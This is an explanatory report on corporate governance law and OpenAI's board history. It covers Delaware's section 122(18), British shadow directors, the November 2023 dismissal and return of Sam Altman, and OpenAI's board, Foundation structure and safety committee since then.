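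In April 2026 the Court of Chancery read section 122(18) broadly in a dispute between Masimo, a medical technology company, and Joe Kiani, its founder and former chief executive. Kiani's employment agreement sent disputes to courts in California. The judge treated the agreement as a stockholder agreement because it dealt with board composition and control rights, according to Fenwick's *Delaware Court of Chancery Applies New DGCL § 122(18)*. A chief executive who owns shares may therefore be able to put protections against the board into what looks like an ordinary employment contract. But the ruling decided only where Masimo could sue, according to Mondaq's *Court of Chancery Enforces Non-Delaware Choice of Forum in Corporate Governance Contract*. It left open whether Kiani's other protections were valid.

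### The argument over section 122(18)

The argument for the new section is mainly that it gives investors certainty. An investor may pay more for shares, or invest at all, only because the company promises a veto over certain decisions. If a court can cancel that promise ten years later, the next investor will pay less or insist that the company incorporate elsewhere. This is a major concern in Delaware. Several companies had already moved away, and Bloomberg Government's *Delaware High Court Rulings Seen as Staving Off Corporate Exits* reported that observers expected the *Moelis* reversal to help keep others. Four law professors filed a brief supporting Moelis in the appeal, according to Olshan's *Law360 Reports on Delaware Supreme Court Case to Protect DGCL*.

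The objection to section 122(18) is that it lets directors sign away powers that exist to protect other people. A board full of a founder's friends could promise never to dismiss him, and the promise would still bind the company after those friends had left. A later board that discovered serious misconduct might have to pay damages for dismissing him, or face a court order blocking the dismissal. The other stockholders would have had no vote on the promise. They could presumably still sue the directors who signed it for breach of fiduciary duty, which the section doesn't remove, but they would first have to find out about the agreement.

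An AI developer could use the section to protect its chief executive from the board, or to give a safety-minded stockholder a veto over the release of a dangerous model. The argument from certainty is strong for a disclosed agreement with an investor who paid for a specific right. It is much weaker when the agreement mainly keeps one person in charge, because a board most needs the power to dismiss that person when it learns something nobody knew at the signing.

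### Shadow directors in Britain

British law holds some people who exercise hidden control over a company legally responsible. Section 251 of the Companies Act 2006 defines a shadow director as a person whose directions or instructions the company's directors are accustomed to follow. Lawyers and other professional advisers don't count merely because directors take their advice. The Act applies directors' general duties to shadow directors wherever those duties are capable of applying. These include duties to promote the company's success and to avoid conflicts of interest, so a person can't escape them just by staying off the board.

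Witney argues in *Duties owed by shadow directors* that it is hard to become a shadow director. The directors must habitually follow the person's instructions, so a single instruction isn't enough. But the Court of Appeal has read the definition fairly widely. According to CMS's *Shadow directors*, it looked for real influence over a company's affairs, and that influence need not extend beyond the core activities. Even so, a senior position in a parent company doesn't make someone a shadow director of its subsidiary. National Law Review's *UK Legal Update De Facto vs Shadow Directorships* describes a case in which a director of a holding company introduced two clients to a subsidiary, which lost money when they defaulted. The court held that he was not a shadow director of the subsidiary.

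Even if OpenAI had been a British company, Altman's promise would not have made Brockman and Sutskever shadow directors, because they were already directors with all the duties of the position. Someone who was not on the board could have held the same power without being a shadow director, because the promise let its holders instruct Altman rather than the board, and they would probably have used it only once.

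### Altman's promise under these rules

No court has ruled on the promise itself, so any view of its legal effect is extrapolated from these cases. The promise raises three separate questions: whether a court would enforce it, whether it bound OpenAI's board, and whether the three men had to tell the other directors about it.

A court would probably not enforce Altman's promise, although the reason depends on whose account is right. By Brockman's account, Altman volunteered the promise and got nothing for it. Contract law generally requires each side to give something, so that would be a gift, which courts don't usually enforce unless someone has relied on it and been harmed. In *The New Yorker*'s account, Altman got the title of chief executive in return. Brockman and Sutskever could not grant that title by themselves, but as directors they could promise to vote for him. If they did, they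 gave up their freedom to use their own judgment, much as Stoneham and Davies had. They might instead have promised only to work under him, which would be a more ordinary bargain. Even then, it is hard to see what damages a court could award, because Brockman and Sutskever would have lost only a say in who ran OpenAI, not a salary as McQuade claimed.

Altman's side of the bargain is easier to defend. Unlike McQuade's contract, which restricted the board's power to replace an officer, Altman's promise to leave limited only his own freedom. The Delaware Code lets any officer resign at any time by written notice, even if the board objects.

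The promise did not bind the board because OpenAI was not a party to it. Brockman and Sutskever remained free, and legally obliged, to vote as they thought best. But Seitz worried that directors might feel bound by an agreement even when it went against their judgment. In this case, if Brockman had wanted to dismiss Altman and Sutskever had not, Brockman might have felt that voting to dismiss him would break the spirit of the deal.

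As a nonprofit, OpenAI can't use some of the ways a company could make such a promise binding. Clark and Dodge could make their bargain because it could damage only what they owned. OpenAI's nonprofit had no owners, so even all eight directors together could not have waived the public's interest in its mission. Founders who hold shares can also agree on how to vote them, and a written agreement like the one among Anthropic's founders has that advantage. Section 122(18) would not help either, since it covers contracts between a company and its stockholders. But Delaware lets a nonprofit's charter depart from the usual rules on management, so OpenAI could probably have given two named directors the power to remove the chief executive if it did so openly in its charter.

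Disclosure is the hardest question. No rule in the Delaware Code plainly required the three men to report the promise. The closest is section 144, which covers dealings between a corporation and its directors or officers, such as appointing a director as chief executive. It protects such a deal from certain lawsuits if the board knows the material facts, including any personal interest, and a majority of the disinterested directors approve. The section encourages disclosure but does not require it, and a deal that is fair to the corporation can get the same protection without disclosure.

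The duty of loyalty gives a better argument for telling the board about the promise. When the directors chose Altman, at least two of them may already have had a private understanding with him about when he would leave. A careful director would have wanted to know that before voting. The three men could answer that the promise was too informal to matter, and a court might well accept that if Brockman's account is right. The court would be less likely to accept it if the promise had helped Altman get the job.

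Altman could have made the promise more reliable by putting it in writing. Delaware lets a director submit a resignation that takes effect when a stated event happens, and Altman could presumably have written a similar letter resigning as chief executive if Brockman and Sutskever jointly asked him to. He could probably have withdrawn it before they asked, because the law expressly allows irrevocable resignations only for directors who fail to win a required share of the vote. But he would have had to deliver the letter to OpenAI, which would have made the arrangement much harder to keep from the rest of the board.

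## OpenAI's dismissal and return of Sam Altman, November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman. They were Sutskever, one of the company's founders, and three outside directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at a Georgetown University research centre. The other two directors were Altman and Brockman, both also founders. By the night of November 21 the board had agreed to take Altman back, and of the four who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

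### Four votes out of six

Dismissing Altman required four votes on the six-member board, so the three outside directors needed the support of one of the other two founders on the board, Brockman or Sutskever. OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority of the board to act in writing, without notice or a formal meeting, so Altman could not use his seat to block them.

Sutskever provided the fourth vote to remove Altman. He could not rely on the founders' promise because it also required Brockman's agreement, and Brockman supported Altman.

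In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He would not call this planning, because removal had not seemed feasible. He had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) described him as spending that year collecting evidence. That sounds more methodical than his deposition, in which he said he gathered his screenshots after the outside directors asked for them.

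The board had nine members at the start of 2023. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd then left for separate reasons. The table shows how their departures changed the vote count, assuming that the same four directors would have voted against Altman throughout.

| | Directors | Votes needed | Votes against Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| November 17, 2023 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| After Altman and Brockman lost their seats | 4 | 3 | 4 |
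| After Sutskever changed sides | 4 | 3 | 3 |

On the larger board, the four would have needed the vote of one of the directors who had left. Zilis might have joined them, since she testified in 2026 that she had raised concerns about Altman. But Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the courtroom that she also sent him a warm message after his dismissal, so her vote is hard to guess.

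For months the remaining six directors could not agree on replacements. Electing a director also took four votes, so the three executives and the three outside directors could each block the other side's candidates. Two new allies on the board would have saved Altman, but one would not, because four votes are a majority of seven but not of eight.

Before Altman's dismissal, the outside directors nearly lost a member. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, McCauley testified that Altman lied to another director about whether McCauley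 wanted Toner off the board. Altman told the jury that he disagreed with the former directors who accused him of misleading them. If Toner had left, the three founders would have been a majority of the five remaining directors and could have chosen new directors without any outside director's consent.

### What the directors had not heard

Toner testified that the directors had talked of "a pattern of behavior", with no single cause, Fortune (2026) reported. The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Neither Toner nor McCauley accused him of one major deception.

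The best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner learned of it from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson and colleagues. She was not surprised, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things", and she concluded that Altman had little interest in helping the board oversee him. Zilis said that the whole board had complained about a launch "without any semblance of board communication". She may not be impartial, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* noted, but her account matches Toner's on this point.

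Altman may reasonably have thought that the release of ChatGPT was too small a matter for the board. OpenAI released it as a research preview, built on a model that customers could already use, and few people at the company expected it to become famous. But that left Altman to decide what the board needed to know in order to supervise him, which was the directors' complaint.

Another dispute concerned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund, even though he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI replied that putting the fund in his name had been the quickest way to start it, that it had always meant this to be temporary, and that he had no financial interest in the fund. If that is right, he would have lost nothing by telling the directors.

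The board had other reasons to ask about financial interests. Zilis testified that she had worried about a possible deal between OpenAI and Helion, a nuclear energy company in which both Altman and Brockman had invested. Helion had no product yet, and she said the idea "felt super out of left field". Such a deal can be sensible, but directors need to know who stands to gain before they can judge it.

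The safety complaints were more serious for a nonprofit with OpenAI's mission. A joint OpenAI and Microsoft panel, the deployment safety board, reviewed new models before release. According to Keach Hagey's March 2025 report in *The Wall Street Journal*, Altman told the directors in late 2022 that the panel had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, which OpenAI was about to release. Toner asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one.

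Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India through its search engine, Bing, before the panel had reviewed it. According to Hagey, the outside directors learned of the test when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it during the meeting. Microsoft ran the test, so skipping the review was not obviously Altman's fault, but it bothered the directors that they had heard about it from an employee rather than from him.

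Murati testified that, while she was chief technology officer, Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the panel (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). She answered "no" when asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth. She also said that he pitted executives against one another and undermined her in her job.

McCauley testified that the directors' main way of overseeing the company was in question because they had "real doubts that we could trust" what the chief executive told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). In Aghion and Tirole's model, a board can investigate by itself if it makes the effort, but OpenAI's part-time directors got most of their information from Altman. What they learned independently often came from Twitter or from an employee who happened to speak up.

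David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit board should not accept incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive. Musk's lawyers paid him $1,500 an hour, and he testified on the assumption that their version of the facts was true, but his general point is uncontroversial.

When Musk's lawyer listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had sworn that Altman lied or misled them, Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, according to The Mendocino Voice. He also denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying" and called himself honest and trustworthy, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. These broad denials establish little about what happened in any one incident. But the witnesses against him weren't neutral either, since Toner and McCauley had to justify a dismissal that had failed, and Sutskever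 and Murati had since founded competing companies.

### Sutskever's memos

In autumn 2023 Sutskever told the three outside directors what he thought of Altman. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked if he had screenshots. Sutskever put together a memo, and on its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. The directors had asked only for evidence, but Sutskever thought they should dismiss Altman.

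Ilya Sutskever sent his memo about Altman only to the outside directors, in a disappearing email. He did not send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever also sent the board a critical memo about Brockman.

The memo on Altman had 52 pages. Sutskever confirmed this under oath, with the memo in front of him as an exhibit. Farrow and Marantz described about 70 pages of messages, documents and commentary that Sutskever and others had compiled. Their figure probably covers more of the material, perhaps including the Brockman memo, which would then have been about 18 pages long.

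The memo was weaker evidence than its length suggests. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever believed what she told him without checking it. One allegation, about Altman's departure from an earlier job, reached him third-hand from Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, through Murati, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He did not know whether the model in Murati's story about the lawyers had gone through a safety review. He suggested in the memo that the directors speak to several other employees, but he did not know whether they did. Asked in 2025 whether relying on secondhand knowledge had been a mistake, he said that such knowledge could be very useful but was "an invitation for further investigation".

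Besides the memo, the directors had Toner and McCauley's own experience of the ChatGPT launch and the safety approvals. Screenshots of a person's own messages are also good evidence, even if they come from a colleague with a grievance. Still, much of the case for removing Altman came from one executive, whom the directors were about to promote to his job.

### From Friday to Tuesday

Around noon Pacific time on Friday, November 17, Altman joined a video call from a Las Vegas hotel. Sutskever told him that he was dismissed and that an announcement would follow shortly. Altman asked how he could help, according to 凤凰网's account of Hao's book. The directors also removed Brockman from the board but wanted him to keep his job.

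The board gave the public essentially one line of explanation, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and offered no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion that year, got almost no warning. Brockman quit within hours, and three senior researchers followed, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

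Employees wanted to know what Altman had been less than candid about. An internal memo the next day said only that the cause of his dismissal was not "malfeasance". According to Quartz (2026), Altman testified that he had learned little more than they had, and that he felt he was watching years of his work "about to be destroyed".

The directors did not win over the remaining executives. Sutskever described a meeting at which the executives argued that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be contrary to its mission. He recalled Toner answering that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Her answer is defensible as a statement about a nonprofit's duties, but it was a bad thing to tell people whose jobs were at stake. Toner later told *The Wall Street Journal* that the directors had dismissed Altman to strengthen OpenAI.

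Altman's side organised quickly. Farrow and Marantz reported that he worked from his San Francisco home with lawyers, the communications consultant Chris Lehane, and Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb. McCauley testified that she and other directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Microsoft and the investment firm Thrive Capital pressed for his return. Thrive was about to lead a sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt.

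On Saturday or Sunday, the remaining directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy with the idea and that the other directors were more open to it. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised what he called practical obstacles. Microsoft might have blocked even a merger that both boards wanted, if the veto that Amodei said he had found in the 2019 contract was still in force.

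By Sunday the directors were negotiating with Altman at OpenAI's offices, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati was trying to bring Altman back. The directors replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming site Twitch, after two other technology executives had reportedly turned them down. Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft, which OpenAI's employees could join.

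On Monday, employees wrote to the board that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft unless every director resigned and Altman and Brockman were reinstated. They also complained that the board had replaced Murati. The usual count is that 745 of the 770 employees signed, or 97%. Other accounts give slightly different totals because names kept coming in, such as the "more than 700" out of about 770 in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Murati signed first (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*).

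Sutskever signed too, and publicly regretted his "participation in the board's actions". He had been offline for most of the weekend and, according to Reuters, did not know at first that Microsoft had offered to take in OpenAI's staff. Observer reported that in court he called his reversal a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt, and said he had feared that the company would otherwise be destroyed. He did not say that he had changed his mind about Altman's honesty.

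Sutskever's reversal did not change the board's legal position. With Altman and Brockman off the board, four directors remained, and the other three could outvote him and refuse to resign for as long as they liked. But they had lost the support of the only remaining director who worked at OpenAI and knew its staff, and if they had stayed, the resignations employees had threatened would soon have left the company with about 25 people.

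Late on Tuesday, November 21, the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chairman, and the economist Larry Summers joined as a director. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. The agreement was a compromise, since the staff had demanded that every director leave, but it clearly favored Altman. He later pointed out in court that the old board had formally dismissed him, rehired him and appointed its successors, California Insider reported.

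### Why the staff sided with Altman

Loyalty explains the first resignations, since Brockman, Pachocki and two other researchers quit on Friday, before anyone had offered them jobs at Microsoft. It does not explain the letter very well. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, although together they had supplied most of the written case against Altman, and Murati testified that her problems with him continued after his return. The 745 signatures therefore don't show that everyone who signed trusted his honesty. Toner has said that many employees feared retaliation if they failed to support him, which would make the signatures even harder to interpret.

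Employees had a strong financial reason to want the crisis over. As a hypothetical example, suppose an employee hoped to sell $2 million of shares, and thought the sale had a 90% chance of going ahead if Altman returned but only a 20% chance if he did not. Altman's return would then raise that employee's expected proceeds by $1.4 million. The share sale did go ahead after he returned.

The money depended on Altman only because investors thought he was essential. Employees would have been just as rich under a successor whom Thrive and Microsoft accepted, but the directors did not have one ready. Money also doesn't predict everyone's behaviour. Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman despite holding vested shares that, according to evidence unsealed for the trial, were worth about $4 billion. He testified that he had not been concerned about losing his equity.

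Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees made their threat to leave credible. Without it, they would have had to look for jobs separately, and few employers had the computing power to continue their work. Microsoft could hire them all at once and already supplied the computers OpenAI used. Zilis recalled Nadella saying at the time that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". She found this terrifying because it sounded like the kind of control OpenAI's founders had tried to avoid.

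The offer also meant that employees took little risk by signing. They wrote only that they "may choose to" leave, which committed them to nothing, and they had somewhere to go if the board refused their demands. The letter is therefore poor evidence of how many would have gone to Microsoft. But the directors could not safely test the threat, because losing even half the staff, including most of the senior researchers, would have been a disaster.

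The board made all of this worse by saying so little about its reasons. Employees deciding whether to sign the letter could see the loss the dismissal might cause, but the board had given them only one sentence about candour, with no examples. Some might have accepted the loss if the directors had told them about the safety approvals.

Of these explanations, Microsoft's offer was probably the main reason the threat was so large, because the letter followed it within hours and the signatories threatened to accept it. Money and loyalty gave employees reasons to do so. The directors could not do much about any of these in a weekend, but they could have explained their decision.

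### Whether a better process would have worked

The people best placed to help the board objected to how it acted. Robertson and colleagues report that Murati testified that "the board had not followed a process that could be trusted". Khaleej Times reported that she wanted Altman to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

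With more preparation, the directors could have interviewed the people named in the memo or hired a law firm to do so. They could have written down the two or three incidents they were willing to defend in public, and spoken to Microsoft before the announcement. Above all, they could have confirmed Murati's support before making her interim chief executive. Sutskever testified that he had discussed Altman's removal with her "for a long time", so they had some reason to expect her support, but by Sunday she was working for Altman's return. Toner said that Murati had been waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize how much her own position would influence the outcome.

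Murati gives a different account. According to 凤凰网科技, she told a Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that she had known at every point that she needed to provide continuity and stability, and that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly. Field concluded that the documents from her deposition mostly confuse her own story. However, an executive can complain about a chief executive and still want to keep him, and plenty of executives would like the board to restrain their boss without removing him.

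The directors had reasons to hurry. They believed that Altman would stop them if he found out, and a law firm's investigation would have been hard to hide from him. They also needed all four of their votes. If each director independently had a 90% chance of holding firm for another month, the chance that all four would do so was about 66%. Sutskever changed his mind in three days, so 90% may be too high.

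The directors' silence is harder to defend. They could have described the ChatGPT launch and the missing safety approvals without betraying a source, because they had learned of both themselves. Quoting the screenshots, however, would have exposed Murati and perhaps others, and any specific accusation might have brought a lawsuit. Toner did talk publicly about ChatGPT, the Startup Fund and safety information in 2024, too late to affect the outcome.

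The dismissal may well have failed whatever the board did. Murati had seen more of the evidence than almost anyone and still wanted Altman back, so showing it to 770 people might have changed few minds. Even a perfect investigation would not have changed OpenAI's need for Microsoft's computers or stopped Microsoft from hiring Altman the same weekend. Dismissing him would have put the share sale at risk however tactfully the board did it. According to California Insider, Altman has said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a governance failure.

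Whether the dismissal could have succeeded depends largely on how far preparation could have reduced the harm of losing Altman. In terms of the earlier example of key-person risk, where a new chief executive was worth 50 units more than the current one, OpenAI's directors seem to have expected about 30 units of harm and faced about 60. A clear explanation, a willing successor and a call to Microsoft might have brought the harm below 50. They might also have brought it only to 55, and the board would still have lost, though more slowly.

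Murati's testimony makes the more hopeful view somewhat more plausible. She objected to the board's process and the risk that the company would collapse, but did not defend Altman's conduct. If she had stayed on as chief executive and told the staff why, the directors would have had someone whom employees and Microsoft already knew. Brockman and his allies would still have left, and many others might have followed, but it is much harder to imagine 97% of the company signing a letter against her.

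## OpenAI's board since 2023

The agreement that brought Altman back left OpenAI with three directors, Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. By September 2026 there were eleven, and Altman was the only one who worked for the company. The outside directors can now dismiss him without a founder's vote, which they needed in 2023. It is less clear that they know enough about how he runs OpenAI to judge whether to dismiss him, or that the company would hold together if they did.

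### The WilmerHale review

Altman had accepted an investigation when he returned. Taylor and Summers oversaw it and chose the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out, as OpenAI (2023) announced that December. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a few paragraphs summarizing their findings, and the board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman.

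According to the summary, trust between the old board and Altman had broken down. The directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. They had acted within their broad discretion, although Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They had also acted hastily and had not warned key stakeholders, made a full inquiry or let Altman respond.

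That last finding applies an odd standard, because very little that a chief executive does obliges a board to dismiss him. Directors normally ask whether the organisation would be better off with someone else. The summary also did not explain what Altman had been less than candid about. WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement accurately described its reasons for dismissing him. This presumably means the directors sincerely believed he had misled them, but it does not settle whether he had.

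The finding about safety can be reconciled with Toner's complaint about the missing approvals for GPT-4 if the directors were bothered by Altman's account of the approvals and not by any danger from the additions.

OpenAI never published a full report, and there may not be a written one. OODA Loop (2024) wrote that the lawyers had submitted their report, but OpenAI's summary mentions only briefings to Taylor and Summers. Altman told *The New Yorker* that he believed all the directors who joined after his return had received oral briefings. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie" (quoted by thezvi). The accuser is anonymous, and Altman was describing a belief, so he may have been mistaken. But if the accuser is right about the briefings, some directors have been supervising Altman without having heard the results of the only outside inquiry into his conduct.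 Some board members told the magazine that doubts about the report could make another investigation necessary.

The scope of the review is also in dispute. thezvi, summarising the magazine's account, called the investigation "mostly fake" and wrote that it had looked only at narrow claims of possible crimes. OpenAI described a much broader inquiry into management and governance issues that people had raised with the old board or that the lawyers had found themselves. Outsiders can't tell which description is right without a report. Taylor and Summers were also awkwardly placed to oversee Altman, since they owed their seats to the agreement that restored him, and a finding against him would have reopened the crisis they had joined the board to end.

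### New directors and conflicts of interest

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, and three new directors joined with him: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. The board also adopted new governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, and set up a whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors.

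Of these changes, the hotline most directly addresses what went wrong before. The old board's outside directors learned of Microsoft's test in India only by chance, from an employee. Employees can now report such things anonymously. It is not public whether anyone has used the hotline to report on Altman, or who reads the reports first.

Simo later became one of Altman's most senior executives. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes every director except Altman as independent. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and campaigners who opposed OpenAI's restructuring, agreed that they are independent under a narrow definition, but argued that most have business ties to OpenAI that could affect their judgment.

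*OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website critical of the company, has collected examples of financial ties between OpenAI's leaders and companies it does business with, many of them from documents in Musk's lawsuit. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI. D'Angelo, Altman and Brockman all own shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. Altman has stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. The largest is in Helion, the nuclear energy company that had worried Zilis. A US House committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to examine Altman's dealings.

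Owning such a stake is not misconduct. The usual remedy is to disclose it and leave the decision to others, but OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict policy, so outsiders can't check whether that happened. Business ties also don't dictate how a director votes, as D'Angelo's vote to dismiss Altman in 2023 shows.

### The Foundation's stake and its votes

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The nonprofit would have kept a stake and concentrated on charity. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, objected, and OpenAI dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control. On October 28, 2025 it completed a different restructuring, known as the recapitalisation. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation that the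 Foundation controls.

The Foundation received 26% of OpenAI Group, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. By September 2026 the Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain worried in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution would be better for the public.

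The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, rather than its 26% stake. Class N gives it the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and the right to remove them. Other stockholders cannot appoint directors, but a two-thirds vote of the stockholders can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal with its 26%, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. The Foundation would then choose the replacement. So investors could not easily keep Altman in his job by removing his opponents, and no investor could replace directors alone, as Zuckerberg can at Meta.

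Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, including Altman, make up the entire board of OpenAI Group. The other two Foundation directors are Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. OpenAI said it wanted the two boards to overlap to avoid "fragmented governance". The table shows two ways the directors could dismiss Altman, assuming everyone votes and a simple majority decides.

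| Route | Directors voting | Votes needed | Votes needed from the nine on both boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group's board dismisses Altman | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| The Foundation's board removes some of his supporters from OpenAI Group's board, which then dismisses him | 11 | 6 | 4, if Kolter and Christiano agree |

Kolter and Christiano could therefore decide a close vote. Four directors who lost five to four at OpenAI Group could win six to five at the Foundation if both men voted with them. But if six or more of the nine Group directors wanted to keep Altman, the two men's votes would not change the result.

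The overlap also makes it hard to see the Foundation as a separate check. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain argued that if the directors feel loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's powers mostly protect those directors from the other stockholders.

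### What the attorneys general required

Each attorney general agreed not to oppose the recapitalisation in return for a list of commitments, but neither approved it as such. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan. The two lists are very similar, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, gives the terms in detail.

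On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, not stockholders' financial interests. On everything else, they have the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation to balance the two. OpenAI has not said publicly how it decides what counts as a safety and security issue, and the answer could affect Altman's job. WilmerHale found that the old board had not dismissed him over product safety. If OpenAI Group's directors lost trust in him again for similar reasons and did not consider it a safety issue, they would have to weigh the stockholders' losses before acting. If they decided that a chief executive's honesty about safety reviews is a safety issue, they would have to ignore those losses.

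Most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, but its own board decides which directors qualify. Directors who sit on both the Foundation's board and OpenAI Group's must take annual training on their separate duties. The Foundation had one year to ensure that a second of its directors did not also sit on OpenAI Group's board, and Christiano's appointment met that deadline about six weeks early. OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, but it had not published the first one by September 2026.

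The Foundation must approve any sale of OpenAI Group and any change to its mission, and must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to either. The Foundation's directors can also give up its Class N shares, and with them its control. The attorneys general could then argue that the directors had breached their duty to the mission. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that under state law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

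California's memorandum has no terms about choosing or dismissing the chief executive. The attorneys general secured the directors' power over the company and a say for its safety committee, but left the board to decide who should run OpenAI.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can delay or stop the release of a model, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk tests. It also oversees how OpenAI Group develops models. Kolter, who chairs the committee, cannot join OpenAI Group's board, but he can attend all its meetings as an observer and must receive the same information as its directors, including anything on safety and security.

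Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony is the best available answer to Weissman's charge, though he did not say which models the committee delayed, or why.

The committee can block the release of a model that Altman wants to sell, but only the full boards can replace him. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it has formal authority over releases, and its real authority depends on how much it can find out for itself. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help the committee, whose members are part-time directors. The Foundation had hired grantmakers but had no chief executive of its own. When a lawyer asked Taylor at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, he called it a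 "grantmaking organization" and said that OpenAI Group was the part that "ensures safety". The question was about research, not oversight, but if the committee relies on the company's staff for information, it has to trust the people it is supposed to check.

Christiano's arrival should help. He worked at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop a standard method for training models on human feedback. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at about 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but stressed that these were rough personal estimates. He is unlikely to approve releases without asking questions. He also wrote that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders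 should judge the company by behaviour they can verify.

### Musk v. Altman

In his lawsuit, Musk asked a federal court in California to remove Altman and Brockman from their positions, which OpenAI's board had not managed to do. On May 18, 2026, the jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late.

The verdict settled very little about the board. The jury did not decide whether Altman had misled the old directors, whether the Foundation really controls the company, or whether the new directors had supervised him properly. It also did not decide whether the witnesses who accused Altman of dishonesty were right.

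The trial gave the directors sworn testimony about Altman's honesty, and they could have reopened the matter immediately without a court's help. There is no public sign that they did. They may have studied the testimony and decided that Altman should stay, which would be a legitimate use of their judgment, but they have not published their reasoning.

### Brockman and the executives who left

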